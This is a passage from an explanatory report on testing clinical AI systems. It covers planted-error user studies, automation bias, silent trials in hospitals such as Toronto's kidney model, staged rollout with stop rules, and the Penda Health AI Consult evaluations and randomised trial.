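Testers need three results on the same cases, with the same scoring: the person alone, the system alone, and the person with the system. In a crossover design, each user does some cases with the system and others without it, and the testers vary which cases each user does with the system. Differences between strong and weak users, or easy and hard cases, then largely cancel out. No user should see a case twice, because she might remember the answer.

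Testers need to plant errors in some of the system's advice. If a system errs in 2% of cases, a doctor who works through 20 cases will probably see no errors, and the test will not show how she responds to one. The planted errors should imitate failures from the earlier tests and include omissions, which caused most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark. Testers can create an omission by deleting a necessary action from otherwise sound advice. Most of the advice should stay correct, because users who see an error in every second case may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

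An overall accuracy score mixes two behaviours, and testers should measure them separately. One is how often users adopt correct advice after getting a case wrong themselves. The other is how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. The gain from the system is then roughly

(share of cases where the user is wrong and the system right × share adopted) − (share where the user is right and the system wrong × share abandoned)

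Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how advice from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature, changed the answers of 46 dermatology physicians. The physicians answered 736 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physician adopted the correct answer in 110 of them (64%). In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician abandoned the correct answer in 17 of them (35%). Physicians also changed six correct answers to wrong ones although CORA was right. The net gain was 87 correct answers, or 11.8 percentage points.

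That gain depends on how often CORA's challenges are right and how often they are wrong. If wrong challenges outnumbered right ones by more than about 1.8 to 1, and these physicians kept responding to them in the same way, they would do worse with CORA than without it. A model that deteriorates after a distribution shift could make a higher proportion of wrong challenges while its users trust it as much as before.

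### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, of how wrong advice affects diagnosis. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% range of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases in the group given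 errors and 90.5% in the other group.

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected scores only on the three altered cases, the adjusted loss on those was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been even larger.

Since every physician had access to ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

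Experience gives only partial protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
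|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the product was imaginary and the experimenters set its error rate. A real product would probably be wrong less often, which would reduce mistakes but might also make radiologists less watchful.

Time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice, and in 29 they corrected a mistake after good advice. Under time pressure, the 7% rate barely changed, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. The sample was too small for the planned statistical tests, so this finding needs further testing.

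### The study of 101 physicians

Wu and colleagues examined how much good advice physicians leave unused, which none of these experiments shows. They recruited 101 US physicians in general specialties, such as family and emergency medicine, for a randomised crossover study published with the NOHARM benchmark. Each physician wrote plans for six benchmark cases, two in each of three arms: conventional references without AI, a chat with GPT-5.4, and any resource the physician liked. The team scored the 606 plans with the same severity-weighted F1 used for the models' answers.

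Plans were better in both arms that allowed AI, but the gains were modest, and many AI systems scored higher alone than the physicians did with help. Some physicians hardly used the assistant. Across the 222 cases in which physicians messaged it at all, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages. The transcripts contain many appropriate recommendations that did not appear in the physician's plan. If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and GPT-5.4's own advice, because each contained useful recommendations that the other lacked.

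It is uncertain why the physicians left so much out. They may have disagreed, run out of patience, or thought some steps too obvious to write down. The strict automatic grader may also have penalised doctors who write tersely. Physicians who used AI did better than those who didn't, and the gap was wider than the one between the arms, but they had chosen to use it and may have differed in other ways. Because the researchers planted no errors, the study gives more evidence about physicians neglecting good advice than about them trusting bad advice.

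Earlier trials had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial in which physicians using GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer. It also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. In these last two trials, physicians using the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

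### Members of the public

Patients know less than clinicians and so are less able to check a model's advice, yet the model depends on them for its facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person read up to two of ten invented scenarios, then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

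| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking to a user | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the models' users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

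Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and users added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Users were hardly better at choosing among these than someone picking at random, since 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

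Tests without human users did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on relevant exam questions while the people using them scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with language models playing patients, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real users. Simulated patients can help a developer find faults early, but a good result with them is poor evidence that the public will be able to use the system well.

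The trial took place in 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better alone but don't know whether their users will benefit. They might, because the newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested often asked the patient a question, which could recover missing facts. The trial's participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in pain may describe their own better or worse. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. This trial gives limited support to the advice on triage, because people using the models chose the level of care about as well as the other participants.

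### Is human review enough?

Developers often answer concerns about errors by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision, and some evidence supports them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after they saw the AI's output in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). In 12 of those 32 (0.2% of all observations), they had adopted a wrong prediction. These percentages are low partly because the model was wrong only 120 times, but the pathologists also adopted only one in ten of its wrong predictions.

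*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, also found no sign of copying. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had first talked to a chatbot from the notes of physicians whose patients had not. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a dangerous error from the chatbot.

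The experiments with planted errors are evidence against this, as is at least one case from practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

A reviewer can also be less accurate than the system. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), a later study of the Thai eye software, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues had retina specialists check every image as a safety measure. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, and the specialists' was 84.8%. If the specialists made every final decision and the software did not influence them, more cases would be missed than with the software alone. Referring every patient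 flagged by either would miss fewer cases but cause more false alarms.

Wu and colleagues add that busy clinicians have little time to check the model's output, and that people probably cannot keep reviewing every case as the volume grows. Omissions are especially likely to get past a reviewer who examines only what the model wrote.

The share of wrong advice that clinicians accept therefore ranges from about a tenth in the lung trial to well over half in the mammogram experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, which may explain part of the difference. Human review reduces harm, but a safety case that relies on it needs a catch rate measured for that product and its users. If 40 doctors each see three planted errors and together catch 108 of the 120, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval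 of about 83% to 94%, or somewhat wider because each doctor supplies three results. If the hazard analysis assumed a catch rate of 99%, the doctors' review has failed its test as a safety control.

### Measures that might help

Training is the most common remedy. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent a large loss of accuracy. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the loss would have been greater without training.

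Showing clinicians explanations of a model's advice has had mixed results. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Written reasoning may work better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in radiology cases, and physicians were better at spotting and correcting a model's errors when the diagnosis came with an explanation of how the model had reached it.

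Citations can make physicians more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians adopted correct advice from CORA 76.9% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. When CORA's advice was wrong, physicians who had started with a correct answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases where the advice seemed supported, compared with 23 of 25 where it did not. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so those already inclined to believe an answer may have read its sources more generously. Testers can check whether the citations themselves affect physicians' decisions by randomly assigning which wrong answers come with a plausible but irrelevant source.

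Warnings about particular answers have helped modestly. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). The two cues appeared together, so it is unclear which one helped.

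Three language models supplied the ratings behind the traffic light. Veeva's registry entry for the trial lists them as GPT-5.1 and models from Anthropic and Google. They may detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves. When all three share a mistake, the physician sees a green light next to wrong advice and, like the readers of CORA's citations, may trust the advice more than they would without the light. Tests of such a display should include such cases.

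## Silent trials in the hospital where the system will be used

Tests with users show how people respond to a system's advice, but they rely on prepared cases. In a silent trial, which some hospitals call shadow mode, the finished system runs on data from current patients while the staff who treat them can't see its output. A wrong label therefore can't delay anyone's treatment, and staff can't respond to an alarm in a way that changes the recorded outcome.

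### Running the trial

The team starts by connecting the model to live data. Developers often train a model on a data warehouse, which is a cleaned and rearranged copy of the hospital's records. In use, the model has to read the live database that staff are working in, where the same blood result may have a different name or may not have arrived yet. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford matched each live data field to its counterpart in the training data.

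The team also chooses what triggers a prediction, either an event, such as a doctor signing a test order, or a timer that runs every 15 minutes. The trigger determines which patients the model scores, so it must match the intended-use statement. The model will also score any patients whom earlier tests excluded because of something that happened later in their care.

As in external validation, the team keeps the model, the threshold and the data processing fixed. With a language model, the team also keeps the instructions and the version fixed.

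The software stores each prediction, with its time and inputs, where the treating staff can't see it. At Stanford, once the outcome is available, a second program adds it to the stored prediction. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days, for example, the program later checks whether the patient was readmitted. Other outcomes require a person to check them. For the invented X-ray product, radiologists would re-read every image that the software labelled urgent, plus a large random sample of the rest to look for collapsed lungs it missed.

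Finally, the team compares the results with the pass marks. For this product, the 95% range for sensitivity must lie above 85%, and the software may flag at most 8% of images. Images that the software never labels also count. For example, if it finds 90% of the collapsed lungs in the images it receives, but a faulty connection loses 6% of all images, it finds just under 85% overall (0.94 × 0.90).

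### Hidden warnings about patients in danger

Before the trial starts, the hospital has to decide what to do if the software detects a danger that staff have missed. Suppose it labels an X-ray urgent, and the radiologist has missed a collapsed lung. If nobody looks at the stored output until the trial ends, the patient may come to harm that the warning could have prevented. If the software alerts the treating team directly, the trial is no longer silent, and staff have to deal with false alarms from an unproven system.

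One compromise is for a clinician outside the treating team to review disagreements every day, which can take little time. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, AI software disagreed with the radiologist's report on 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays. An outside radiologist reviewed all the disagreements in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 X-rays with clinically relevant findings that the reports had missed. The other 99% were false alarms or unimportant differences, so sending every disagreement to the treating staff would have wasted their time. At the same rates, reviewing the disagreements from 100,000 X-rays a year would take less than 20 hours and identify about 190 X-rays with missed findings.

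A daily review may still be too slow for a large collapsed lung. The hospital's rule should state how soon the reviewer looks, which findings justify calling the treating team, and who makes the call. For the analysis, the trial team should keep the software's original label and the radiologist's original report, because a call changes the care that follows.

### The infant kidney model in Toronto

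Some babies have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. It can go away by itself, but some children have a blockage that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and may add a test that involves a radioactive tracer and a catheter. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery. The model could spare some children the more invasive tests.

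The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on images from current clinic visits and hid the results from the clinical team. This first silent trial covered 523 kidneys, counting each kidney once per scan, and 136 had a blockage. The table shows what happened in that trial, during the researchers' search for the fault, and in a second trial.

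| Test data | Change to the model or images | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of original data | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and kidney side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Every age set to zero | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| First silent trial | Every side set to zero | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
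| First silent trial | Images re-saved as JPEG; age and side added | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| First silent trial | Images re-saved as JPEG; images only | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial | Retrained; JPEG; age and side added | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Second silent trial | Retrained; JPEG; images only | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity of 100% was meaningless. It would still have passed a test that set a threshold only for sensitivity. Kwong and colleagues report a 95% range of 0.50 to 0.50 for the AUROC, which suggests that the model gave almost every kidney the same score. Ranking these kidneys at random would have produced a range of about 0.44 to 0.56. A change in the mix of patients would normally weaken the ranking without erasing it, so the near-identical scores point to a fault in the input.

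The team suspected that differences in the patients, as well as in the images, had contributed to the failure. Children in the silent trial were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%). Both differences were statistically significant, but adjusting for them barely helped. Two groups of patients nearly always differ in some way, and the difference may have little to do with the failure. Changing one suspected cause at a time and repeating the test, as the team did, can show which differences contributed to it.

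The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, while those in the silent trial were PNGs. Cropping and adjusting the new images in the same way as the old ones didn't help. When the team also saved them as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and the model may have relied on the patterns this leaves behind. A stress test with the same scans in both formats could have caught the fault before the trial.

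Even after this repair, specificity was only 26% to 32%. The team had set the threshold on earlier data to give a sensitivity of 90%, but on the new images it gave 98% to 99%. The model's scores were apparently too high for the old threshold. The AUROC did not show this problem because it measures only how well the model ranks kidneys, and the model was ranking them well again. At a specificity of 26%, it would still flag about 290 of the 387 kidneys without a blockage.

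The first trial's data could no longer serve as an independent test, because the team had used them to work out the fix. Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on the original and first-trial data together and tested it on 711 further kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91 with age and side as inputs and 0.92 without them, so the model didn't need them. The improvement over 0.85 could have come from the retraining, the new patients or both.

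Only 75 of the 711 kidneys had a blockage, so about four in five of the model's flags would be wrong. Its negative results are more useful, because the version with age and side would rule out a blockage in about 345 kidneys, of which only about two had one. These figures are uncertain because the 75 blocked kidneys belonged to only 28 children. The model found every blocked kidney in girls, but there were only six, so its true miss rate in girls could plausibly be as high as 39%. The figures are also uncertain because the researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the child later had surgery, and surgeons and families differ in when they choose surgery.

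### Results at other hospitals

Most drops in performance are smaller than Toronto's. Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models silently at Stanford for five weeks in early 2023, each predicting whether a blood test would give an abnormal result. All 12 had a lower AUROC than on past data. The drops averaged about 0.05 and ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium. Possible reasons include changes over time, imperfectly matched data fields, and information in the data warehouse that was not yet available when the doctor ordered the test.

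A silent trial can also confirm earlier results. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicts whether a child's stay will be short or long. In a six-month silent trial covering 1,052 admissions, the model was right about 78% of the time, in line with its earlier tests.

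Language models can lose accuracy too. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches clinical notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On past notes, its F1 score for detecting current side effects was 0.92. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The silent trial scores also cover whether the system found a stated cause and degree of certainty, but on the past notes it had done as well on those tasks as on detection. The team had developed the system's instructions on only 26 notes, all from patients with the same side effect, and the new notes came from later years and used different templates. Performance fell even though both tests took place in the same health system.

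### The lack of a standard method

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Most reported the AUROC, predictive values and similar measures. Far fewer checked the output against patients' true condition as established at the hospital, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Such checks matter because a team can calculate an AUROC from billing codes without anyone confirming which patients were ill. Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, adds in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical value.

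A check can be thorough without two experts labelling every case. In the immunotherapy trial, an oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 notes. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.91 for whether a side effect was present), so the assistant labelled the rest alone.

The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials, though some specialties have advice on installing AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that followed guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. The project ran its software in shadow mode first, then used the results to choose settings and prepare the hospital's DCB0160 safety case.

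Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is trying to write general guidance on silent trials. The bioethicist Melissa McCradden leads the project, which grew out of her work at the Toronto hospital. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that a silent trial can cover much more than accuracy. A hospital can also use it to choose thresholds, check data security, compare results between local groups and test whether the system fits into daily work. The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI* calls this broader version a translational trial.

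The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) sets out a plan to study current practice, survey experts to produce guidance, and create materials for hospitals and patients. The scoping review is part of the first stage. According to Adelaide University, the guidance was still in development in February 2026. Health AI Partnership's *The CANAIRI in the coal mine*, an undated notice for a talk, mentions early findings from the expert survey and a toolkit in preparation. McCradden wants silent trials to become mandatory. The Toronto study, which she co-wrote, is a strong example in favour, but some hospitals would find a general requirement hard to meet.

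### Missing reactions, slow outcomes and rare events

Because staff never see the output, a silent trial gives no evidence of how they would react to it. That evidence has to come from tests with users and from later trials in which staff see the output.

Some outcomes take too long to observe during a silent trial. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model that runs silently every morning on the day's heart outpatients in Amsterdam. It predicts whether each patient will die or have an unplanned hospital stay within two years, so researchers need two years of follow-up to check one day's predictions in full. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the final one. In Amsterdam, that might be hospital stays within three months, although a model that predicts those well could still be poor at predicting later deaths.

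Rare events are a particular problem for small hospitals. If the team testing the X-ray software wants 400 collapsed lungs for its sensitivity estimate, the hospital group with 100,000 X-rays a year would see that many in about five months, but a hospital with 5,000 would need eight years. Using fewer cases would make the estimate less precise. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* reports a silent test on 100 hospital encounters, in which a tool that screens for opioid misuse had a sensitivity of 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 99%. Small hospitals could pool their results, but the average might then hide a failure at one of them.

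### Costs and consent

Computing is often the cheapest part of a silent trial. Stanford's cloud services cost less than $300 for the five weeks, and the language model in the immunotherapy trial cost about $18.50 for all 884 notes. But Stanford also needed engineers, data scientists, specialists in its record system and network security staff. People also have to establish the correct answers. In a separate experiment by Gallifant and colleagues, research staff took a median of about seven minutes to label a note by hand, so 884 notes would take roughly 100 hours. The team also warns that fees for commercial models may be too high for smaller institutions without a bulk contract.

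Hospitals can often run silent trials without asking each patient for consent. Gallifant and colleagues obtained a waiver because the research involved minimal risk and did not change anyone's care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review in the United States, although the ethics board must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

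Ethicists disagree about what to tell patients. Applied Clinical Trials reports a proposal in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that research with no negative effect on patients could go ahead without consent, provided the hospital notifies the public. Harvard AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues for telling the patients themselves whenever an AI trial may affect decisions about their care, even if an ethics board has waived consent. This would apply to a trial in which a reviewer can act on a hidden warning, but not to a completely silent one, which doesn't affect those decisions.

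In Toronto, 68% of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire supported using AI in their child's care, while others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about it. The questionnaire was about AI that helps with care, so it does not show how many families would object to a hidden test. A hospital that relies on public notice can at least say in the notice whether anyone will act on the software's warnings during the trial.

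## First supervised use, randomised trials and the decision to release

After a silent trial, the hospital can let staff see the system's output. Errors can now reach patients, so a few trained people use the system first, under close review, and the hospital widens its use in stages. A randomised trial then compares patients treated with and without the system.

Two guidelines list what researchers should report, but neither sets a minimum level of performance for the system. DECIDE-AI, from the group that warned against starting large trials too early, covers small first studies, where researchers should report how users responded to the system and what went wrong. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, where they should report the software version, how staff handled its inputs and outputs, and an analysis of its errors.

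### Staged exposure and stop rules

For the invented X-ray product, the first users might be four emergency doctors at one hospital who have practised on simulated cases that included wrong labels. They use the software only on weekday shifts, when a radiologist can read every image within an hour. On the same day, a reviewer compares the software's label, the doctor's first reading and the radiologist's report. If the first stage goes well, the hospital adds more doctors, then night shifts, then other sites. Each stage needs its own pass mark, because a mistake that a colleague would catch during the day may go unnoticed at night.

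Close review can continue after a product is on sale. El Arab and colleagues describe a commercial product that was introduced in stages, with a second reading by a consultant, a search for missed cases and a count of patients who came back.

The hospital writes its stop rules before the first patient, for the same reason that it fixes pass marks before a test. Some events should stop use at once, such as a doctor sending home a patient with a collapsed lung because the software labelled the case routine. For less serious mistakes, the hospital can set a limit. Suppose it will tolerate mistakes linked to the software in 1% of cases, and a reviewer checks the first 200. A rule to stop at the sixth mistake would halt a system with a true rate of 1% about 2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% about 94% of the time. Even if the reviewer found no mistakes in 200 cases, the upper 95% confidence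 limit for the true rate would be about 1.5%, by the rule of three.

Stopping a trial early because the system seems to work is risky. If researchers look at the results five times and stop as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, a useless system has about a 14% chance of appearing to work. Researchers who plan such looks therefore require stronger evidence at each one.

### Two reviews of AI Consult

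Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has an unusually full public record of introducing a language model. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often have no senior doctor to ask. In February 2024, Penda gave these officers AI Consult, which sends visit notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model and returns advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version, in which clinicians pressed a button and chose one of four prompts.

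*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases soon after the launch. The team rated each answer from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding) and found none harmful. It gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess the remaining one because the notes had too little detail.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and reached a different conclusion. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the system's answers (7.8%). Clinicians' final notes reflected 67 of them, 25 fully and 42 partly.

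Both reviews examined the first version of AI Consult. If 7.8% of its answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random 100 would be 0.922^100, or about 0.0003, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the reviews.

The two groups probably counted different things. Penda's team gave each answer a single score, so several paragraphs of good advice with one wrong drug could still earn a 3 or a 4. The panel answered a separate question about whether an answer contained anything harmful, and counted omissions, such as leaving a dangerous diagnosis off the list. It also counted minor concerns, which made up 78 of the 115. The other 37, or 2.5% of all answers, raised major concerns. If Penda's team would have marked only those as harmful, it had about an 8% chance of finding none in 99 answers, so that result is not very surprising.

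The reviewers differed too. Penda's quality team was judging a tool its own organisation had built, while the panel consisted of 30 physicians Penda had recruited through a public advertisement. The panel's ratings have their own weaknesses, since most records had only one reader and a single physician supplied 10 of the 37 major ratings. When the researchers reviewed the major cases again, they found that many were judgement calls. In most of the major cases, the tool had left something out, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down.

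Sampling may explain some of the gap, because the panel read only answers to the most comprehensive of the four prompts, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. The underlying model may also have changed, since AI Consult launched three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, which the panel assessed. But a hospital should plan for the higher figure, because it comes from a larger sample and from reviewers who looked specifically for harm.

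Agweyu and colleagues were more worried about what clinicians did with the advice. Harmful recommendations reached the final notes 58% of the time, while clinicians acted on only 22% of helpful ones. The 58% may overstate the tool's effect, because a mistake that the tool merely endorsed would have stayed in the notes anyway. Even before the tool gave advice, the clinicians' own first drafts raised safety concerns in 37% of visits.

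Penda's follow-up of the harmful recommendations found no injured patients. This is reassuring, but the search relied on clinic records and incident reports, which may not include patients who went elsewhere. Even with perfect follow-up, 67 cases without an injury are compatible with an injury rate as high as about 4%.

### A new version and 39,849 visits

Clinicians used the first version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with one that checks every visit in the background. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. These changes could affect the advice and how clinicians responded to it, so the earlier safety results were no longer enough to show whether the tool was safe.

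Penda's staff tried to break the new version before launch. Korom and colleagues describe a loop in which acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the half-finished notes, and so another alert. If advice arrived as the patient was leaving for the pharmacy, the clinician had already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it.

Penda then gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the first month, an induction period, exposed faults that testing had missed. For example, the tool raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take. Clinicians also ignored many red alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits still ended with an unresolved problem, about the same as among clinicians without the tool. After Penda introduced coaching, local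 champions and recognition for good use, the share fell to 20%.

Korom and colleagues compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in total. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 55% of visits to 48%, so they remained common.

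Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Staff filed seven safety reports in the AI group and five in the other, and Penda's investigators attributed no harm to the tool's advice. OpenAI helped to pay for the study and several of its employees co-wrote the paper, so an independently led trial would be more valuable.

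### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran that trial at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. Randomising patients would have made each clinician switch between working with the tool and without it, and anything she learned from it would have carried over to patients in the control group.

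The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency department, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

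An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. A review that early can detect only large harms. With 500 patients in each group and a normal failure rate of 2%, each group would have about 10 failures. If the tool doubled that to 20, the difference could still be due to chance. The researchers set no rule for stopping the trial early if the tool appeared beneficial.

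| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital stays | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% range of 0.55 to 1.08. The odds of failure with the tool could therefore be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher than without it. Reviewers linked none of the serious events to the tool.

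The trial's abstract describes the tool as safe, but the discussion section states that finding no difference does not establish equal safety. For deaths and hospital stays, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might cut the odds by more than half or nearly double them. The trial also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group, compared with 29 in the other group. If a third of these patients had treatment failures, they would add about 20 failures to the AI group and 10 to the other, and that gap of about 10 is larger than the raw difference between the groups.

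### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, yet the adjusted odds were lower. This can happen when the groups contain different proportions of patients from clinics with high and low failure rates. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures at both clinics:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
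| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
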